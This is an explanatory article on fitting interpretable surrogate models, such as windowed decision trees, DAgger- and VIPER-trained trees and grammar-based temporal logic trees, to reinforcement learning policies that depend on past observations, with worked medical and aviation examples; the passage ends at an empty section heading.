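# Surrogate models for explaining temporal dependence in sequential decision policies

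## Policies that depend on the past, and what a surrogate of one is

A policy is a rule that chooses an action at each step of a task from what it has observed. It may steer a robot arm, play a video game or recommend a treatment. Today it is usually a neural network, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by imitating recorded behaviour. Some of these networks use events from many steps back. Their weights do not show which events, so researchers fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour and study that instead. A surrogate can be a decision tree, a finite-state machine or a temporal logic formula.

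A policy needs information about the past when the current observation is not enough to choose the right action. Suppose a robot must add a set number of scoops of coffee to a grinder. At each step it receives an observation, which consists of camera images and readings from its own joints. If the images look alike after one scoop and after two, the robot cannot tell from the current observation whether to add another. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, tested robots on tasks of this kind. A policy without memory did no better than guessing. It made the right choice about the next scoop half of the time, and it found the drawer that held a hidden object, out of four drawers, a quarter of the time.

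This situation is called partial observability. The world is in some state, and the policy receives only an observation that depends on that state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of the video game Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its velocity. The missing information is often in the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions up to the current step. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so it cannot use this information. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1994 proof that the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the history. Many of the leading robot policies that Torne and colleagues surveyed in early 2026 still acted on the current observation alone.

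### How a network receives the past

The simplest method is to give the network a window of its last k observations together. The Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari games, received the last four screens as one input. Four screens are enough to work out the velocity of a ball, and Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any of the 49 games in the original experiments that remained partially observable with four screens. However, an event more than k steps old drops out of the input.

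A recurrent network receives one observation per step and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t, it combines the previous hidden state mₜ₋₁ with the observation oₜ to get mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ), then computes its action from mₜ. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the Deep Q-Network with a recurrent layer and tested it on a version of Pong that blacks out each screen with probability one half. The network received a single screen at a time and still played well. Some units in the recurrent layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. In principle the hidden state can hold a trace of any earlier input, but nothing in the vector identifies it as a trace of the past.

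Transformers use attention, which means that at each new step the network computes how much weight to give to each earlier step still within its reach. Transformers came late to reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that no one had yet shown the transformer to be a useful memory there, and presented a modified architecture to make training stable. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, found that a transformer learned partially observable tasks faster and more stably than earlier recurrent networks. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, reported that transformers solved tasks that depend on an observation from 1,500 steps earlier. Reading the attention weights as a list of the inputs that matter is risky, as the robot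 policy of Torne and colleagues shows. Its video encoder attends over past frames in every fourth layer and passes on only the representation of the current frame, so that representation already mixes past and present when the rest of the network computes the action.

Some designs add a memory outside the network, which raises the question of whether that memory is an input or part of the policy. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent walks across a grid towards a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down, until it presses a button that turns the force off. The observation does not show whether the force is on. If the agent has one bit that it can write to and observe, a reactive policy solves the task perfectly. This policy is reactive with respect to the enlarged observation but depends on the past with respect to the original one. The same is true of any recurrent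 network, because its action is a function of its hidden state. An analysis of which past inputs matter must therefore treat the memory as part of the policy, and the environment's observations and the policy's own actions as the inputs.

### Temporal dependence

Write aₜ for the action at step t. The history is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the policy π assigns a probability π(a | hₜ) to each action a. The policy has temporal dependence if there are two histories h and h′, equally long and ending in the same observation, such that

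π(· | h) ≠ π(· | h′).

The dot stands for all actions at once, so the two histories lead to different distributions over actions even though the current observation is the same.

Ni and colleagues measure how far back the dependence goes by a policy's memory length. This is the smallest n for which the policy's choice of action depends only on the last n observations and the actions between them. A reactive policy has a memory length of at most 1, and a policy with temporal dependence has a memory length of 2 or more. Memory length can be much shorter than context length, which is the number of recent steps the policy receives. For example, a network may receive the last thousand steps but use only the last three.

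The history should include actions as well as observations because, as *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) explains, an action changes both the world and what the robot will observe next. A policy can also use its own actions as a memory. Ni and colleagues estimate that the reward in a task named Repeat First depends on the whole episode, but that an optimal policy needs a memory length of only 2, presumably because it can copy its last action.

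The definition is hard to apply in practice because it counts any difference in probabilities, however small. A neural network rarely produces exactly the same probabilities after two different histories, so on a strict reading nearly every network with a memory has temporal dependence. One usually wants to know whether the difference is large enough to change the chosen action on histories that actually occur.

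A small medical example, adapted from Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, makes this concrete. They simulated 1,000 patients over nine time steps. At each step a patient had a diagnostic test, positive or negative, and ten further measurements that had no bearing on the decision. The simulated doctor treated the patient if any of the last three tests, including the current one, was positive, on the assumption that treatment has to continue for a while after the symptoms end. Pace and colleagues fitted their model to the doctor's decisions directly. Suppose instead that a neural network has learned the rule, and that someone who has only the network wants to recover it. Here are three patients whose current test is negative:

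| Patient | Three steps ago | Two steps ago | One step ago | Now | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | negative | positive | negative | negative | treat |
| B | negative | negative | negative | negative | do not treat |
| C | positive | negative | negative | negative | do not treat |

Patients A and B have the same current test result but get different actions, which is temporal dependence by the definition. The memory length is 3, and patient C's positive test is too old to affect the action. If the current test is positive, the network treats the patient regardless of what came before, so the dependence is visible only when the current test is negative.

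Patient C also helps detect a network that repeats its previous action whenever the current test is negative. Such a network would be right about A and B but wrong about C, who was still due for treatment one step earlier. Real policies with memory can fail this way. The failure is known as causal confusion, and it occurs when a policy learns to copy its earlier actions instead of responding to what caused them. A network can therefore depend on the past in a way that the task does not require, and a few well-chosen histories may be needed to notice.

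The definition compares only histories of equal length so that it excludes dependence on elapsed time alone. A policy that always turns off a stove at step 100, for example, acts the same after any two histories of equal length. Most timing tasks, though, involve both elapsed time and past events. *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) includes one in which a robot turns a stove on, waits for the required time and turns it off, and *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) has a similar one. If the stove can go on at different moments, the robot has to keep track of when it went on and count from there. A network could follow the medical rule in the same way, by counting the steps since the last positive test and stopping treatment when the count reaches three.

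A policy can plan future actions without having any memory. *When Plans Change, Remember* (Smelova, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how many robot policies compute a chunk of several future actions from one observation, carry out the first few, and then compute a new chunk. The third action in a chunk is based on an observation that is already two steps old, so comparing histories at every step would find temporal dependence even in a policy with no memory. Comparing them only at the steps where the policy computes a new chunk avoids this.

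### Surrogates, and the forms they take

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a surrogate model as an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy. To make one, researchers typically run the original network, record its inputs and its actions, and train the simpler model to predict the actions from the inputs. (Engineers also use the word for a fast replacement of a slow simulator, as in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026). That kind of surrogate stands in for the environment, not for the policy.)

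A global surrogate imitates the policy in every situation that may arise. A local surrogate covers one decision, or the situations close to it. For the medical network, a global surrogate would be the whole three-test rule. A local one for patient A might be "treats because the test two steps ago was positive", which is correct for that patient but doesn't help explain the decision for patient B. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) builds local trees from arbitrary policies to estimate how each policy will behave over the coming steps. Local surrogates can stay small even when no small model would fit the whole policy. But a single local surrogate cannot show how far back an input can be and still affect the policy's decisions, which is often what one wants to know about temporal dependence.

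The alternative to a surrogate is a policy that is readable by design, such as a decision tree that learns the task and acts. Because the tree is the policy, its fidelity is not in question, but it has to perform the task well enough. With a surrogate, the network still performs the task, but the surrogate may describe the network inaccurately. Among the works on interpretable policies that Saulières reviewed, up to 2024, 54 present policies that are readable by design and 34 present surrogates. Half of the surrogates are decision trees, and two works convert a recurrent network into a finite-state machine. The recurrent tree of Pace and colleagues does not quite fit either group, because it is a readable model of decisions that people made.

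A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The reader starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each answer until reaching a leaf, which gives the action. For the medical rule, three questions are enough: is the current test positive, was the previous one positive, and was the one before that positive? Any "yes" leads to treatment, and three "no" answers lead to no treatment.

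A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, is in exactly one of them at a time, and moves between them as inputs arrive. In a Moore machine, each state is labeled with one action. The medical rule needs four states. A positive test always moves the machine to "positive now". Each negative test moves it to the next state, first "positive one step ago", then "positive two steps ago", then "nothing recent", where it stays until the next positive test. The machine starts in "nothing recent", and every other state is labeled "treat". The current state is enough to apply the rule, so the machine does not store a list of past tests.

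Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences, and two of its operators are common in this field. F x means that x holds at some point, and G x means that x holds at every point. In logic textbooks, both usually refer to the future. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, apply them to a finished recording, so that F is true if any value in the recording is true and G is true if all of them are. In our example, the whole condition for treatment is F(positive) over the last three tests, and the condition for withholding it is G(negative) over the same tests. The stretch of time matters as much as the operator, since using F(positive) over the full history would also lead to treatment for patient C.

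All three versions are correct because someone who already knew the rule wrote them. A fitted surrogate may be wrong even if it agrees with the network at most steps. Suppose that one test in fifty is positive, independently of the others. A tree that checks only the current test would then match the network at about 96% of steps, even though it has no temporal dependence. So for any surrogate, we need to know which past inputs its action depends on and whether the original network depends on them in the same way.

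## Decision trees fitted to a window of past observations

The most direct way to find out which past inputs a policy uses is to give a decision tree the last k observations and train it to predict the network's actions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original network in its environment for many episodes.
2. At every step, record the observation and the action that the network chooses.
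3. Join each observation to the k − 1 observations before it, so that the input for step t is xₜ = (oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ₋₁, oₜ).
4. Fit a tree that predicts the action aₜ from xₜ.

The Deep Q-Network received its four screens in the same way. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes this technique, frame-stacking, as the standard remedy for partial observability. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the window is meant to approximate a summary of the past that is sufficient for the decision. In a surrogate tree, the window also lets a reader see which past observations the tree uses, because each question refers to one measurement at one step, such as the test from two steps ago.

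Most researchers fit the tree with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the recorded steps in one group. It tries every input and every threshold, and keeps the split that makes the two groups most uniform in their actions. The Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₐ², is the usual measure of how mixed a group is, where pₐ is the share of action a in the group. It is zero when all the actions are the same. CART then splits each group the same way until its actions are all the same or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf predicts the most common action in its group.

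CART chooses each split without looking ahead to later ones, so a test's place in the tree is not a reliable guide to its importance. In the medical example, the three relevant tests are equally informative at the root if their results are independent. Small random variations in the sample then determine which test comes first, and a tree may start with the oldest test and still state the rule correctly.

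### How agreement grows with the window

The medical rule shows how to choose k. Suppose each test is positive with an illustrative probability of 0.2, independently of the others. This example leaves out the start of an episode, when fewer than three tests exist. The rule withholds treatment only if the last three tests were all negative, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512.

A tree with a window of one uses only the current test. If that test is positive (probability 0.2), the rule always treats, so the tree should treat. If it is negative (probability 0.8), the two earlier tests were both negative with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The tree should then withhold treatment, which matches the rule in 64% of these cases. Overall, the tree matches the rule 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 71.2% of the time.

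With a window of two, at least one test is positive with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the tree correctly treats. Otherwise it withholds treatment, which is right unless the missing third test was positive. The agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.872, or 87.2%. A window of three contains everything that the rule uses, so agreement reaches 100%. For any k up to 3 the formula is

agreement(k) = (1 − 0.8ᵏ) + 0.8³.

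Once the window covers all the past observations a policy uses, lengthening it does not improve the tree's agreement with the network. One can therefore estimate an unknown policy's memory length by fitting trees with increasingly long windows and measuring their agreement with the network on held-out episodes. The estimate is the window length k at which agreement levels off.

The rise is easy to miss if positive tests are rare, as in the earlier example, where one test in fifty was positive. The table compares that case with this one and also gives the share of the network's treatments that the tree reproduces.

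| Window k | Agreement, 20% of tests positive | Agreement, 2% of tests positive | Treatments reproduced, 2% of tests positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.2% | 96.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 98.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When treatments are rare, a tree fitted to a window of one observation misses two thirds of them, so it helps to plot a separate curve for each action.

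A flat curve can also reflect a weakness of the tree. Suppose a network treats exactly when the last two tests differ, and half of all tests are positive. Neither test alone helps predict the action, so CART's splitting criterion doesn't favour either of them over an irrelevant measurement for the first split. A small tree might then agree with the network no better at k = 2 than at k = 1, even though the network uses both tests. If the curve levels off below 100%, the network may use something older than the window, it may choose its actions partly at random, or the tree may be too small.

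### Letting the tree act

So far the data come only from episodes in which the network acts. A tree fitted to these data can agree closely with the network on those episodes but perform badly when it chooses the actions itself, especially if the window includes past actions. Suppose the tree receives the current test and the previous action, but no earlier tests. The best tree for the network's episodes treats if the test is positive and otherwise repeats the previous action, which is wrong only for patients like C. Such patients make up 0.2 × 0.8³, or 10.2%, of the steps. Agreement is therefore 89.8%, which is higher than for the tree with two tests. But when this tree chooses the actions, it never stops treating a patient after the first positive test, so in the long run it treats at every step and agrees with the rule only 48.8% of the time.

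*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how mistakes compound in imitation learning in general. A mistake can take the imitator to situations that the original policy never reached, where it has no data and makes more mistakes. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step of the original policy's episodes, it can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts for T steps itself. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, compared with the one expected if mistakes did not compound.

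Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with a tree fitted to the network's own episodes. The tree then acts, and at each step the network supplies the action it would have chosen. CART fits a new tree to the old data and these new pairs of observations and actions, and the cycle repeats. The procedure keeps the tree that does best in validation. A recurrent network has to receive every observation in the tree's episode from the beginning, because its output depends on its hidden state.

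DAgger corrects the tree that treats forever. In that tree's own episodes, many patients have a negative test and a previous treatment but are no longer due for treatment. If these episodes make up half of the data, "do not treat" becomes the more common label for that combination, by 52% to 48%. The next tree therefore treats only after a positive current test. Its agreement is only 71.2%, but stays at that level when the tree itself chooses the treatments. To do better, the tree needs the earlier tests, which are missing from its window and which more rounds of DAgger cannot supply.

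Ross and colleagues also proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the fitted policies has an error rate in its own episodes close to the lowest that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on all the collected data. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so for trees DAgger is a sensible heuristic without this guarantee. It does seem to help in practice. In a benchmark by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025), imitators trained only on the network's episodes did worse than those trained with DAgger.

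Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, imitated networks that control a four-legged robot 50 times a second and receive their own previous action as an input. They fitted sums of small trees, in which the previous action was the most important input for nearly every joint and gait. A different kind of additive model, fitted to the same networks, ranked the inputs differently. The previous action's importance needs careful interpretation, because successive actions at 50 steps a second are probably so similar that the previous one predicts the next whether or not the network relies on it. The imitators' gaits were unstable until Acero and Li changed DAgger so that the network and the imitator took turns within an episode, with the network acting less and less often.

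### Weighting costly mistakes

DAgger counts all disagreements between the tree and the policy equally, although some matter much more than others. In pole balancing, for example, the wrong push ends the episode when the pole is about to fall, but either push will do at other times. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger for trees that accounts for this difference.

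VIPER uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the network from the start. The weight of a state is

ℓ̃(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the loss from taking the worst possible action there. For a policy with memory, s has to stand for the whole history. In each round, VIPER draws a new sample from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and passes it to CART. States in which every action is equally good drop out. Some networks provide only action probabilities and no Q. For those, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q.

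On the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's tree received seven inputs chosen in advance by a person, not a window of screens. They were the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the paddle. These inputs still carry information about the recent past, since calculating jerk from positions takes four successive screens.

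Later results on the benefit of the weights are mixed. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained short programs made of if-else tests to imitate neural networks. On the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including their more flexible tests and a different limit on tree size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but reports that better combinations of size and performance exist.

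The weights are meant to improve performance, but they can distort an estimate of memory length. Suppose that failing to treat a patient who is due is penalized ten times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment. A tree given only the current test should then treat even when the test is negative, because the patient is still due with probability 0.36. A tree given two tests should also treat when both are negative. Both trees therefore treat everyone and agree with the network 48.8% of the time, so the curve runs 48.8%, 48.8%, 100% and hides the contribution of the second test. Unweighted DAgger is better for estimating memory length.

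### Where a window fails

The number of inputs grows with the window. The simulated patients of Pace and colleagues have eleven inputs per step, so a window of nine steps has 99 inputs, of which the rule uses three. With limited data, some of the other 96 will appear useful by chance. The number grows faster if the tree can compare inputs. The trees of Kohler and colleagues can test the difference between any two inputs, such as a player's current position minus its previous one, which amounts to a velocity. Without such differences, their trees performed much worse than the networks on Atari games. But p inputs give on the order of p² differences, and in games with up to 200 inputs the program ran out of memory until the researchers removed the inputs that never change.

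Decision trees can perform worse than neural networks even without a window of past observations. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, gave both only the current state. On two simulated running and walking tasks, trees with up to 1,024 leaves obtained about half of the networks' reward.

Correlated inputs cause another problem. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a test on the previous frame may separate the actions as well as the same test on the current frame. CART's choice between them can depend on a handful of recorded steps, and if it picks the older frame, the tree relies on the past in a way that the network may not. In Pong, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated, and one of the six tests in a program from Kohler and colleagues used the opponent's position where the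 ball's would have worked. When they substituted the ball's position by hand, the program played the normal game equally well. A difference appeared only in a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

The same kind of substitution can affect a whole tree. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much the decisions changed. The network depended mostly on how heavily the power lines were loaded, while the tree depended mostly on how the grid was connected. Yet the tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and kept the grid running longer than the network did. They warn that these importance scores are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, but the result is a good reason not to assume, without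 a further check, that a network relies on the same inputs as its tree.

A window also handles events poorly when they can happen at different times. Checking for "any positive test in the last ten steps" takes a chain of ten questions, one for each step. Checking for "at least two positive tests in the last ten steps" takes a tree with 55 leaves, because the tree needs a separate branch for every pair of steps where the two positives might fall. Each branch also needs its own examples in the data. The tree cannot express that the same event matters wherever it falls, which is the reason for using tests that refer to a whole stretch of time, such as F(positive).

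No finite window can represent a count kept since the start of an episode. If a policy network permanently stops treatment after the fifth positive test, it may choose different actions for two patients whose results over the last k steps are identical, however large k is. One can add a running summary as an extra input. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) does this for software agents that probe computer networks for weaknesses. The agent receives the latest observation and a matrix that combines all earlier ones, so an operating system identified at step 5 remains visible for the rest of the episode. For a surrogate, though, choosing the summary requires guessing in advance what information the policy network retains.

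### Whether the original networks had memory

Much of the recent work on tree surrogates reveals little about temporal dependence because the original networks act on the current state alone. This is true of the networks of Ringer and Tokic, the power-grid controller, and the balancing task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which reduces a network with two hidden layers to a tree of depth 7. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a tree to a policy that decides when an overloaded language-model service should give lower-quality answers. That policy uses the time, the load and the type of request, but no history. A window of one observation is therefore enough for all of these policies. The observation itself may still include some past information. The power-grid observation, for example, includes timers that show how long a line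 or substation must wait before the next switch.

Networks without memory provide a useful control. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to the policies of a group of drones, which act on their current observations and on messages from their neighbours. The trees matched 97.9% of the drones' actions on held-out data. The trees' 50 inputs included two summaries of the past: the reward over the last five steps and the variety of the last five actions. Under 5% of the splits used these summaries. Farooq and Iqbal say the figure is low because the current state already contains most of what matters. But the networks do not receive these summaries, so any split on them must reflect a correlation with something else or a chance pattern in the sample. A small share of splits on past inputs is therefore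 weak evidence that a network has memory.

An older study, *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), did start from a network with memory. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues had a recurrent network that sets how fast a computer sends data, and needed a version fast enough for a network card. They found that capturing the temporal information in the recurrent layer was the hardest part of the conversion. They replaced this layer with a window over past inputs and then fitted trees to the resulting network. A single tree small enough for the card performed poorly, so they used a sum of up to ten trees, each at most four questions deep. In simulation, the summed trees matched the windowed network almost exactly in data delivered and in delay.

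Fuhrer and colleagues tested the policy on nine artificial combinations of past and current conditions. When the connection was exactly on target, the policy cut the sending rate by 8% if the connection had previously been under-used, left it unchanged if it had already been on target, and raised it by 7% if it had been congested. This is temporal dependence as defined earlier. The evidence comes from the policy's responses to chosen inputs because a sum of ten trees has no single decision path to read. Since the trees imitate the windowed network, they cannot show whether the recurrent network had used anything older than the window.

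## Decision trees whose tests are drawn from a grammar

A tree over a window needs a separate question for each step at which an event might have happened. Lee and colleagues avoid this with the grammar-based decision tree, whose questions are logical formulas about a whole stretch of time, such as "was any test positive?". A grammar defines which formulas the tree may use. They designed the method to classify finished recordings, so it needs a small change before it can imitate a policy.

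### How a grammar defines the tests

A context-free grammar is a set of substitution rules for building expressions. It has four parts:

- **Non-terminals** are placeholders that something else must replace.
- **Terminals** are the symbols that remain in the finished expression.
- **Production rules** list the permitted replacements for each placeholder.
- The **start symbol** is the placeholder from which every expression begins.

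The table gives a slightly simplified version of an example by Lee and colleagues for recordings of aircraft. The placeholders are in capitals, and TEST is the start symbol.

| Placeholder | Permitted replacements |
| --- | --- |
| TEST | F(SERIES) or G(SERIES) |
| SERIES | advisory, or responding, or SERIES ∧ SERIES, or NUMBER < CONSTANT |
| NUMBER | vertical rate, or airspeed |
| CONSTANT | 2, or 5 |

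Here "advisory" is true at each step where a warning to the pilot is active, "responding" is true at each step where the pilot is following it, and ∧ means "and". One possible derivation is:

TEST
→ F(SERIES)
→ F(SERIES ∧ SERIES)
→ F(advisory ∧ SERIES)
→ F(advisory ∧ NUMBER < CONSTANT)
→ F(advisory ∧ vertical rate < CONSTANT)
→ F(advisory ∧ vertical rate < 2)

The result means "at some point, the advisory is active and the vertical rate is less than 2". A program can produce such English sentences by attaching a phrase to each rule.

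The comparison "vertical rate < 2" is true or false at each step of the recording, and ∧ combines that value with the advisory's value at the same step. The full formula, with F applied, is true if the combined value is true at any step. If the advisory is active only at steps 2 and 3, and the vertical rate is below 2 only at steps 1 and 4, the formula is false because the two conditions never hold at the same step. The same formula can combine true-or-false inputs with numerical ones, which is useful when a recording contains both.

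### Searching for the best test

The tree grows from the top down, as in CART, but each split comes from a search for the formula that best separates the classes. Recordings that satisfy the formula go down one branch, and the rest go down the other.

CART can try every split because the data contain a limited number of thresholds. The grammar above generates infinitely many formulas, since SERIES ∧ SERIES can grow without end. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of searching through them:

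- **Monte Carlo search** builds each formula by choosing rules at random until no placeholders remain, and keeps the best formula it finds. A depth limit stops the formulas from growing forever.
- **Grammatical evolution** represents a formula as a list of integers that determine which rules to apply. A genetic algorithm then changes some of the integers, splices lists together, and favours the lists that give good formulas.
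- **Genetic programming** works on the formulas themselves. It exchanges compatible parts of two formulas or replaces a part with a random new one. For example, F(advisory) and G(airspeed < 5) can exchange their SERIES parts to give F(airspeed < 5) and G(advisory).

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) treats the search as a reinforcement learning task in which each state is a partly expanded program that a learned policy can complete.

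All three searches of Lee and colleagues minimize the same quantity, the fitness of a formula e:

f(e) = w₁ · I_G + w₂ · Nₑ.

I_G is the sum of the Gini impurities of the two groups that the formula produces. Nₑ is the number of nodes in the formula's derivation tree, which shows the substitutions that produced the formula. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts. The second term favours short formulas because they are easier to read.

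Suppose that four of ten encounters between aircraft ended in a near collision. F(advisory) is true for all four and for two safe encounters. The group for which it is true has an impurity of 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 0.444, and the other group contains only safe encounters, so its impurity is zero. The longer formula from the derivation above is true only for the four near collisions, so both of its groups are pure. The table sets w₁ to 1 and compares two values of w₂.

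| Formula | I_G | Nₑ | Fitness, w₂ = 0.01 | Fitness, w₂ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F(advisory) | 0.444 | 4 | 0.484 | 0.844 |
| F(advisory ∧ vertical rate < 2) | 0 | 12 | 0.120 | 1.200 |

Lower is better, so the longer formula is preferable only with the small weight. The choice switches at w₂ = 0.444/8, or about 0.056.

Unlike CART, this formula does not weight each group's impurity by its size, so the search may split off very small groups too readily. A test that separated one near collision from the other nine encounters would have the same impurity as F(advisory), 0.444, although it would leave three near collisions among the safe encounters, while F(advisory) leaves two safe encounters among the near collisions.

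Training takes time proportional to m · N · d, where m is the number of recordings, N is the number of formulas that each search evaluates, and d is the depth of the tree. Deeper levels have more nodes, but each recording reaches at most one node per level, so the work per level stays about the same. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) used genetic programming with 1,000 formulas over 30 generations. With searches of that size, training a tree of depth 4 on 7,000 recordings would take about 840 million formula evaluations.

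### Two experiments on recordings

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on Australian Sign Language. The data came from instrumented gloves, which recorded 22 measurements over time. The task was to distinguish eight words, with 27 examples of each. The grammar had F, G, the usual logical connectives, and comparisons of each measurement with one of ten possible thresholds. They repeated the experiment 20 times, training on a random 70% of the recordings and testing on the rest.

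Trees found by genetic programming correctly classified 98.7% of the test recordings of signed words, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary decision tree of the same maximum depth. The ordinary tree received every measurement at every time step as a separate input, and it did poorly because people sign at different speeds, so the distinguishing movement may come at step 20 in one recording and step 30 in another. The formulas used as tests in the evolved trees don't depend on exactly when the movement occurs. In the best tree, the root test separated "same" and "different" from the other six words by checking for a fully bent left little finger, and the next test separated these two by checking whether the right palm ever faced upwards.

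A random forest, which combines many ordinary trees, reached 98.4% when given the same inputs as the ordinary tree, so the main advantage of the grammar-based tree over the forest is that a person can read it. The search method hardly mattered, since random search also reached 98.4%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary tree seems to come from the grammar.

The second experiment concerned ACAS X, a system then under development that warns pilots of possible collisions. The data were 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, each with 77 attributes recorded once a second for 50 seconds. In 863 encounters, the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The grammar had rules specific to aviation, such as allowing headings to be compared only with angles and vertical rates only with plausible speeds.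 It also had a COUNT operator, which gives the number of steps at which a condition is true.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because always predicting "no near collision" would be right 91.4% of the time. The F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model finds. Averaged over the two classes, it was 0.878 for genetic programming, 0.804 for the ordinary tree and only 0.613 for the random forest. Lee and colleagues attribute the forest's low score to its random choice of inputs, which works badly when only a few of many inputs matter.

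Each leaf defines a category of encounters, and one of the trees had six categories of near collision. In one of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude early on, while no advisory was active. The system then withheld a warning because the aircraft seemed to be moving apart vertically. Later they turned back towards each other, and the warning came too late for one of the pilots to respond. In one such encounter, the aircraft crossed at 19 seconds and nearly collided at 38 seconds. F, G and COUNT over a whole recording cannot express this order of events, so the description presumably comes from Lee and colleagues' examination of the encounters in that leaf.

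In both experiments, the trees classified whole recordings by outcome rather than imitating a network's actions. The aircraft trees predicted whether an encounter would end in a near collision, not which warning the system would give at a particular second, so they describe dangerous encounters and not the system's rule for giving warnings.

### From recordings to policies

To turn such a tree into a surrogate for a policy, one changes the records and the labels. Each record becomes the history up to step t, and its label becomes the network's action at step t. An episode of T steps therefore gives T records of different lengths, which the method can handle without padding. Here are the records from one patient in the medical example who had a single positive test:

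| Step | Tests so far | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | negative | do not treat |
| 2 | negative, positive | treat |
| 3 | negative, positive, negative | treat |
| 4 | negative, positive, negative, negative | treat |
| 5 | negative, positive, negative, negative, negative | do not treat |

F(positive) is true from step 2 onwards, so it is wrong at step 5. The formula needs a time limit. Corso and Kochenderfer include such limits in their grammar, with times counted from the start of a recording. For a policy, it makes more sense to count backwards from the current step. The entire rule is then one test,

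F[0,2](positive),

which means "at some point from two steps ago until now, the test was positive". A tree with this test at the root and two leaves reproduces the rule exactly, and the limit directly shows that the memory length is 3.

The grammar reduces tree size more for longer or more complicated rules. "Any positive test in the last ten steps" still takes one question. "At least two positive tests in the last ten steps" takes 55 leaves in a window tree, but only one comparison if the grammar has a time-limited COUNT. A COUNT over the whole history can also express the rule of the network that permanently stops treatment after the fifth positive test.

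The preference for short formulas can hide a time limit, though. Adding [0,2] to F(positive) adds four nodes to the derivation tree, two placeholders and two numbers. On the five records above, the unlimited formula has an impurity of 0.375 and the limited one has zero. With w₁ = 1, the search selects the correct, limited formula as long as w₂ is below 0.375/4, or about 0.094. But if most episodes end soon after a positive test, the network might have stopped treatment in only 5% of the histories that contain one. The impurity of the unlimited formula would then fall to 0.095, and the search would select the correct formula only if w₂ were below about 0.024. With a larger w₂, the tree would omit the time limit, suggesting that a positive test affects treatment forever. Refitting the tree with a smaller w₂ is worthwhile before drawing conclusions about how long past events affect a policy's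 decisions.

Two precautions from window trees also apply here. Successive records from the same episode are almost identical, so the test set should consist of whole episodes rather than single records. The tree should also choose the actions in some of the training episodes, as in DAgger.

### Later trees, and programs over histories

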